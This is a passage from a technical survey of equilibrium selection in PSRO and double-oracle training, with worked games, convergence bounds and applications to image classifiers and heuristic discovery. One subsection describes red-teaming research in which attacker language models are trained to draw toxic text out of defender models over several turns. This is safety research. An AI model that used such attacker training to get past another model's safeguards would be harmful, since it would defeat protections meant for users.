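The attacker–defender game has a single equilibrium in both rounds. The 3 × 2 game from the earlier sections has three, so we can use it to see what happens when there is a choice of equilibrium. Let its rows be saved defenders and its columns saved attackers.

With missing label 1, the solver returns the equilibrium of row 1 against column 1, so the next defender again trains only against attacker 1, and the next attacker only against defender 1. With missing label 2, the next defender trains against attacker 2 in two thirds of its episodes, and the next attacker trains against defenders 2 and 3 in a ratio of three to two. The two runs will probably produce different models, so the solver will be given different games from then on.

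In theory, the choice of equilibrium can greatly affect the number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) includes one general-sum example, in which two players each pick a number. If one number is exactly one higher than the other, the player with the higher number gains a little and the other player loses more. Both players get 0 if the numbers are equal, and both lose if the numbers differ by more than one. When the restricted game contains the numbers from 0 to t, both players choosing t is an equilibrium, and the best response in the full game is t + 1. If the solver always returns this equilibrium, the loop moves up one number per round, which takes about 2^k rounds for k-bit numbers.

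In each restricted game, this slow equilibrium also has the highest total payoff. A trainer who used mixed-integer programming to select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would therefore pick the sequence that takes longest, and no other selection rule is safe in every game either.

Sudden changes of equilibrium between rounds can cause what Wellman and colleagues call thrashing, in which a model loses what its predecessor learned because the training mixture has changed drastically. Adding one model can change which equilibrium Lemke–Howson finds, even if the label stays the same. To limit these changes, a trainer can attach the label to a particular saved model rather than to row 1, run the algorithm from several labels, and choose the equilibrium closest to the previous round's mixture.

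Bighashdel and colleagues suggest another option, which is to find all the equilibria of the restricted game and train a response to each. In the three-equilibrium game, that could mean training three new defenders and three new attackers per round instead of one of each. They consider it an open question how best to divide a training budget between more responses per round and more rounds.

Correlated equilibria avoid part of the problem. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) describes Joint PSRO, in which the solver returns one probability distribution over pairs of models instead of two separate mixtures. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, but choosing the most evenly spread one makes the answer unique. As before, though, the distribution may not give a mixture that a defender can use alone.

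### Strategies that the equilibrium leaves out

In the 3 × 2 attacker–defender game, the equilibrium gives defender 2 no weight. The next attacker therefore never trains against it and may lose the ability to beat it. If a later defender resembles defender 2, the attacker has to relearn that skill.

Lanctot and colleagues make this criticism of double oracle in general. They argue that responses overfit to one particular equilibrium in general-sum games and that, even in zero-sum games, they do not prepare a model for opponents that no equilibrium uses. To address this, they give every saved model a minimum probability. For example, a mixture of 70% the equilibrium x = (0.1, 0, 0.9) and 30% equal weights gives (0.17, 0.1, 0.73), so the next attacker meets defender 2 in a tenth of its episodes.

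The broader mixture is no longer an equilibrium. Against y = (2/3, 1/3), the defender scores 1/6 of a point less with it, because defender 2 scores lower than the others. This does no harm if the trainer uses the broad mixture only for training and keeps the exact equilibrium for deployment and the stopping test. The test in step 4 then needs care, because a model trained against the broad mixture may fail to gain against the equilibrium even though a better response exists.

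The best amount of breadth seems to depend on the game and the stage of training. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared equal weights with two other rules in *Self-adaptive PSRO* and found that none was best throughout a run. Equal weights did well early but levelled off at a high regret. An exact Nash solver is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing training opponents, though not clearly the best one. The case for using it in the final evaluation is stronger, because the trainer then needs to know whether either side can still gain.

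### Trained responses fall short of best responses

A training run finds a good response but not necessarily the best one, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on the true regret. If the run finds no gain, either none exists or the training was too weak to find it.

Wellman and colleagues reproduce a 4 × 4 example of this danger. Both players have the same four strategies. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 respectively against any strategy, while strategy 4 earns 4, 6, 8 and 4 against strategies 1 to 4. An exact oracle would go straight from strategy 1 to strategy 4 and finish. Suppose instead that training only finds the next strategy up.

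| Strategies in the restricted game | Its equilibrium | Gain that training finds | True regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 against 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 2 against 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 against 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 against 4 | 0 | 0 |

Every round adds a better strategy, but the true regret rises until the last round. A trainer who stopped after two rounds because the gains were small would end up with a strategy pair that has more regret than the starting pair.

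We can put the three sources of error together. Let τ be the tolerance in the stopping rule, ε the largest error in any measured average, and η the amount by which the trained response falls short of the best one. When the loop stops, neither player's true regret in the full game exceeds

τ + 2ε + η.

The trainer chooses τ and can reduce ε with more encounters. Nobody can measure η directly, so the best available check is to attack the final mixture with a different training method, or with a much larger budget, and see whether a gain appears. If the response was selected as the best of many candidates, its score should come from fresh encounters, because selecting the highest noisy score exaggerates the gain.

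### What solving costs compared with training

Bighashdel and colleagues name two expensive parts of PSRO, computing responses and simulating payoffs. Solving the restricted game is not one of them.

Suppose each side has 49 saved models and the round adds one to each. The matrices grow from 49 × 49 to 50 × 50, adding 99 pairs to score. At 400 encounters per pair and one second per encounter, scoring takes 11 hours on a single machine. A pivot on a 50 × 50 game updates about 5,000 numbers, so even a long run of 10,000 pivots makes only 50 million updates, which take a small fraction of a second. Training the two new models takes additional time, possibly more than the scoring.

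In the original double oracle experiments, which used a fast, exact path planner, searching for the robot's best path still took at least 90% of the running time, and the linear programs took an insignificant amount. At the other extreme, Wellman and colleagues report a supply-chain game in which a single payoff sample took seven CPU-hours, so one sample for each of the 99 new pairs would take almost 700 CPU-hours.

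A faster equilibrium solver would therefore save almost no time. Extra solver time is better spent running the algorithm from every starting label, restarting it from the equilibria found, and solving resampled matrices to see how far the mixtures move. With ten models on each side, all of this takes little computation. The PPAD-hardness of general-sum games becomes a practical concern only if the restricted game grows to hundreds of models with partly opposed payoffs, and few trainers have the resources to train and score that many.

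### What the convergence guarantees need

Double oracle always terminates in a finite game, because every round before the last adds at least one new strategy and there are only finitely many to add. McMahan and colleagues proved their result for zero-sum games, but this termination argument also holds for general-sum games if the solver returns an exact equilibrium each round. Lemke–Howson does so if it runs in exact arithmetic with a sound tie-breaking rule.

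The other conditions are harder to meet in training. The payoffs have to be exact, and the response oracle has to find an improvement whenever one exists. Bighashdel and colleagues weaken the second condition for PSRO, requiring only that training have some chance of finding an improvement each time and that the loop continue for long enough. Neural networks stored with finite precision form a finite set, but it is so large that a guarantee of finishing before exhausting it is useless.

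There is also no useful general limit on the number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with another number game, this one zero-sum. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest possible number. But because winning by exactly one earns double, the best response is never more than one above the highest number found so far. With 20-bit numbers and random starting points, the loop needs at least a third of a million rounds on average. The equilibrium and the best response are both unique in every round, so changing the missing label or the tie-breaking rule would not help.

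Replacing the Nash solver does not remove the worst case either. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take any rule that computes the training mixture from the restricted game's payoffs alone and, for each N, construct an N × N zero-sum game in which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all N strategies. In some of these games, a different rule would finish after adding only a few strategies, but choosing that rule requires payoffs for strategies the trainer has not yet found.

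## What systems trained this way have shown

Researchers have used equilibrium solvers to train game-playing agents, image classifiers, language models and programs. Most of these systems play zero-sum games, where linear programming can find the equilibrium mixture. Researchers use Lemke–Howson mainly when agents have to solve a small game at every step of learning.

### An equilibrium at every learning step

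Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced Nash Q-learning in 1998 and extended it in 2003. It is a form of reinforcement learning for games that move through a series of states. In each state s, the players choose actions at the same time, receive rewards and move to a new state s′. With two players, each learner keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, which estimate both players' long-run payoffs for every pair of actions in every state. The entries for a single state therefore form a bimatrix game. After each move, the learner updates the row player's table by

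Q_A(s, i, j) ← (1 − α)·Q_A(s, i, j) + α·(r + γ·V_A(s′)).

Here r is the row player's reward, α is the learning rate, and γ discounts future payoffs. V_A(s′) is the row player's payoff in an equilibrium of the game at s′. Hu and Wellman used Lemke–Howson to find that equilibrium in their two-player experiments. The solver runs at every learning step, rather than once per round as in PSRO, but each game it solves has only a few actions.

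The update depends on which equilibrium the solver returns. Suppose the game at s′ is the 3 × 2 example game from the earlier sections, with r = 0 and γ = 0.9. If the missing label is 1, the row player's payoff is 3 and the update target is 2.7. If it is 2, the payoff is 4 and the target is 3.6.

Hu and Wellman's convergence proof avoids this problem by making a strong assumption about the games met during learning. Either all of them have an equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff, or all of them have an equilibrium at which neither player loses if the other deviates. The learners must also use that equilibrium in their updates. Zero-sum games meet the second condition, because whatever a deviating player loses, the other gains. None of the example game's three equilibria meets either condition.

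Hu and Wellman also tried the method on two small grid games that broke the assumption. Learning always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Learners using the method still found a jointly optimal path more often than ordinary Q-learners, which ignore the other player's choices.

Another objection is that each learner has to observe the other's rewards, which a real opponent may hide. Also, in 2005, Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman showed that in some general-sum games, the Q-values alone are not enough to recover an equilibrium in which each player's mixture depends only on the current state.

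Zero-sum versions avoid most of these difficulties. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives pseudo-code for one such version, Nash value iteration, which needs only one table for both players. The players usually draw their actions from the equilibrium of the current state's matrix, and sometimes act at random to explore. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so the update doesn't depend on which equilibrium the solver returns.

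*Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* (2021) used Lemke–Howson for every matrix game it solved. Linear programming would have given the same values. Few training procedures seem to specify Lemke–Howson, probably because most adversarial training is zero-sum.

### Image classifiers and their attackers

In the adversarial examples game from the first section, the payoff is the classifier's error rate, which the attacker wants to raise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* has an example small enough to solve by hand.

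Half of the inputs are at 0 and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. Classifier f₁ outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and classifier f₂ outputs +1 only to the right of 1/2. The attacker can make both classifiers wrong on the inputs labelled +1 by moving them to 0. The attacker's only remaining choice is which way to move the inputs that start at 0, so the error rates form a 2 × 2 zero-sum game.

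| | Move 0 to −1 | Move 0 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| f₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can make it wrong every time. If the defender picks f₁ or f₂ with equal probability for each input, the error rate falls to 3/4 whichever way the attacker moves. The attacker should also randomise, because a defender who knew the attacker would move every 0 to 1 could use f₁ and cut the error rate to 1/2.

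The paper proves that the general game, with infinitely many classifiers and attacks, has no duality gap, meaning that the lowest worst-case error the defender can approach by randomising equals the highest error the attacker can guarantee. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist. To find a good mixture, the paper restricts the defender to finitely many classifiers. It adjusts their weights by subgradient steps, or by solving a version of the problem smoothed with an entropy term, rather than by Lemke–Howson or linear programming. It tests these methods on simulated data and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

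A year later, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, limited both sides to finite sets of choices. The defender chooses among known defences and the attacker among known attacks. Linear programming can solve the resulting zero-sum game.

Mixing looked promising because attacks designed for one defence often failed against the others. On average, only about 22% transferred, and in one case just 0.8% of the attacks made for one defence worked against another. The best single defence classified 52% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under whichever of three attacks was most effective against it. Rathbun and colleagues reported that their mixtures increased robustness by 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with all the single defences they tested.

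Rathbun and colleagues designed three new attacks to make the equilibrium harder to beat, but someone else could still design another. As they note, new attacks have broken many defences soon after publication.

*Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024) applies a double oracle loop, which can add strategies as it runs, to generative adversarial networks. In these networks, a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator classifies data as real or artificial. Each saved setting of a network's parameters is a pure strategy.

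The two classifier studies are now of historical interest. In later work, the players are more often language models or programs, which can generate attacks that no one had listed.

### Language models as attackers and defenders

An attacker trained against one fixed language model tends to repeat itself. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, give an example from earlier work in which 54.7% of the attacks were about stealing and 23.1% about killing. A defender that learned to refuse those two kinds of request would stop most of these attacks, but might remain vulnerable to other kinds.

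Ma and colleagues instead trained populations of attackers to draw out toxic text and populations of defenders to stay harmless and helpful. The models talk over several turns, so an attacker can change its approach after a refusal. Ma and colleagues weighted the saved models using "Nash solvers and fictitious play", and added a measure of diversity to keep the attacks varied. They reported more effective attackers and safer defenders.

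Ma and colleagues also found that the game had the shape of a spinning top, meaning that strategies of middling strength often beat one another in cycles, while the strongest and weakest form fewer cycles. They took this as a reason to keep a population, since a single attacker might exploit only one part of a cycle. Their system combined saved models, equilibrium weights and a reward for diversity, so we can't tell from its overall success which of these helped most.

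The two more recent methods described in the first section, online self-play and the non-cooperative training of Paulus and colleagues (both 2025), do not use the matrix. They update the attacker and defender directly against each other, which avoids having to score every saved pair. But a trainer who wants to know whether an old attack still works has to save the old attackers and test them separately.

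### Programs that solve problems and programs that create them

*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) gives more detailed numbers. In its method, Algorithm Space Response Oracles (ASRO), a language model writes programs for two players. One player's programs are heuristics for problems such as planning a short tour of many cities. The other player's programs generate difficult instances of those problems.

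The payoff is the gap between the heuristic's solution and a reference solution, as a percentage of the reference. The heuristic's side minimizes this gap and the generator's side maximizes it, so the game is zero-sum. The paper gives two ways to solve the restricted game, linear programming and multiplicative weights (also called Hedge), and does not use Lemke–Howson.

The main baseline, Evolution of Heuristics, searches for programs in the same way but trains on a fixed distribution of instances. After eight rounds, ASRO had smaller gaps on all three types of problem tested:

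- **Bin packing.** On a hard benchmark with items arriving from smallest to largest, the gap fell from 40.02% to 12.45%.
- **City tours.** On standard instances with more than 1,000 cities, the gap fell from 4.20% to 3.00%.
- **Vehicle routing.** On the benchmark family labelled X, the gap fell from 25.71% to 13.65%.

In one round of the bin-packing run, the equilibrium mixture put most of its weight on a generator whose items were easy to pack at first but later left many small, unusable spaces. The next heuristic, trained against this mixture, learned to account for the space that would remain after each item was placed, as well as how tightly the item fitted.

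When both methods had 2,200 seconds on the tour problem, ASRO still had smaller gaps than the baseline on every test set, so more computing time does not fully explain the improvement. On the largest instances, though, the difference shrank, with gaps of 3.99% for ASRO and 4.20% for the baseline. ASRO also beat the baseline on four of the five test sets when it used an 8-billion-parameter language model and the baseline used a much larger one.

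A separate comparison on the tour problem gives some idea of where the gains came from. The table shows the average gap in percent.

| Training opponents | Up to 200 cities | 201–500 | 501–1,000 | Over 1,000 | Random, 100 cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed distribution | 0.77 | 1.99 | 3.40 | 4.20 | 0.27 |
| Fixed mix of five kinds of instance | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 3.66 | 0.28 |
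| Latest generator only | 0.30 | 1.06 | 2.22 | 3.50 | 0.22 |
| Saved generators, equilibrium weights | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 2.82 | 0.06 |

On the four sets of standard instances, training on a varied but fixed set of instances achieved between 39% and 82% of ASRO's improvement over the fixed distribution. Training against only the latest generator achieved between 51% and 87%. The remaining gain came from saving old generators and weighting them by an equilibrium, but the comparison does not separate these two changes. Separating them would require a run with the same kind of pool and equal weights.

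The equilibrium was also inexact, because ASRO estimated each payoff from two to five instances per generator, depending on the problem. Noise in the payoffs can shift the equilibrium mixture a lot, so the mixture was probably only a rough guide to the best training opponents.

### A search for better solvers

If a rough equilibrium works well, another rule for choosing the mixture may work better. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, searched for one with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. They started from equal weights and let the system separately change two PSRO solvers, the one that chooses training opponents and the one that weights the final population.

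They scored each version by its exploitability after 100 rounds, which is the players' average regret in the full game. They computed every payoff and best response exactly to keep noise out of the comparison. The search used four small games, and the evaluation added 14 more, including versions of poker, bluffing games and bidding games. The baselines were equal weights, exact Nash by linear programming in the two-player games, regret matching and two rules based on evolutionary dynamics.

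The discovered solver combined a form of regret matching with a preference for the best single strategy. Li and colleagues then removed the parts that contributed little and obtained a simpler method, projection matching:

1. Compute each saved strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's current mixture.
2. Subtract the plain average of these payoffs, and add the results to running totals.
3. Choose the next mixture in proportion to the positive totals.
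4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and return the average mixture.

Projection matching and regret matching give different results in the 3 × 2 attacker–defender game from the previous section. If the attacker always uses attacker 2, the three defenders earn 3, 8 and 7. Projection matching subtracts the average, 6, so the totals grow in the ratio −3 to 2 to 1, and it gives defender 2 a weight of 2/3 and defender 3 a weight of 1/3 however long it runs. Regret matching subtracts what the player actually earned, which rises as the mixture improves, and within a few rounds it puts all the weight on defender 2.

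Projection matching keeps using strategies that are better than average even when another is better still. Li and colleagues do not prove that it converges to an equilibrium. But compared with the baselines, both it and the original discovered solver ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

This is evidence against always training on an exact equilibrium, but exploitability depends on both the strategies in the final population and their weights. A method can therefore score well by training better strategies, weighting them better, or both.

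Li and colleagues partly separated these effects by swapping the two parts of the original discovered solver. Using its evaluation rule to choose training opponents made exploitability on the test games about 3.5 times as high, while using its training rule for the final evaluation lowered it by about 5%. The choice of training opponents therefore mattered much more in this system. This may be mainly because the training rule averaged its mixtures over many iterations, while the evaluation rule returned only the last one, which can be far from an equilibrium.

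The results come from one run of AlphaEvolve on games small enough for exact calculation. All 18 games are competitive, and Li and colleagues leave cooperative general-sum games to future work. Their experiment did not test Lemke–Howson or any other solver on games with two independent payoff matrices.

A further test on random matrix games left out two-player games because linear programming "trivially dominates" there. That is true if the solver has the whole matrix, but less clear if the loop has to find the strategies one at a time, since the worst cases in the previous section were two-player zero-sum games. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's constructions, the distance from equilibrium stays at 2/k until at least round 2^(k−1), even though the loop solves every restricted game exactly.

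### The equilibrium or the population?

Zhang and colleagues measured population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the saved strategies can achieve. It depends on the strategies in the population but not on the weights placed on them, so a rule that trains useful strategies scores well even if its own mixture would be a poor one to deploy.

The table shows their results on a bidding game with 13 cards, averaged over four runs. Lower numbers are better. AlphaRank weights strategies by how often a simulated evolutionary process visits them. Projected replicator dynamics also imitates evolution, but gives every strategy a minimum probability. Global PSRO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

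| Rule for choosing what to add | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to the Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Response to equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Response to AlphaRank weights | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| Response to projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Equal weights did slightly better than the equilibrium for the first half of training and slightly worse at the end. The final difference of 0.037 is smaller than the reported spread of 0.044 for the equilibrium runs. So on this game, training against a plain average of the saved strategies achieved most of what equilibrium training did. Projected replicator dynamics did much worse than either, which shows that the weights matter.

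Global PSRO did far better than all of these rules by changing how it selected new strategies. It trains responses to several mixtures, estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each one, and keeps the most useful. Much of the advantage disappeared when it chose among the same candidates at random, so training varied responses was not enough.

Rewarding variety directly had mixed effects. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of PSRO that pushes each new strategy to differ from the old ones. This lowered the final figure from 0.230 to 0.149 with equal weights, but raised it from 0.193 to 0.211 with equilibrium weights. Li and colleagues found that removing a diversity bonus from their discovered solver made almost no difference. Variety seems to help when the new strategy covers a weakness that the others share, but a different strategy may not do that.

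The exact equilibrium is still worth keeping for deployment. In the 3 × 2 attacker–defender game, deploying the three defenders with equal probability would let the attacker earn 4 by always using attacker 2. Deploying the same defenders with the equilibrium weights would limit the attacker to 2.8.

Responding to the exact equilibrium also works well in very small games. In Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, it was competitive with Global PSRO and sometimes slightly better. The restricted game soon resembles the full game, so its equilibrium is a good guide to which strategies are missing.

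These studies suggest that most of the training gain comes from facing a changing and well-chosen set of opponents, and a smaller part from weighting them by an exact equilibrium. The evidence comes almost entirely from zero-sum games, and the choice of solver and missing label could matter more in general-sum games with several equilibria. None of these experiments compared Lemke–Howson equilibrium weights with equal weights over the same saved attackers and defenders.
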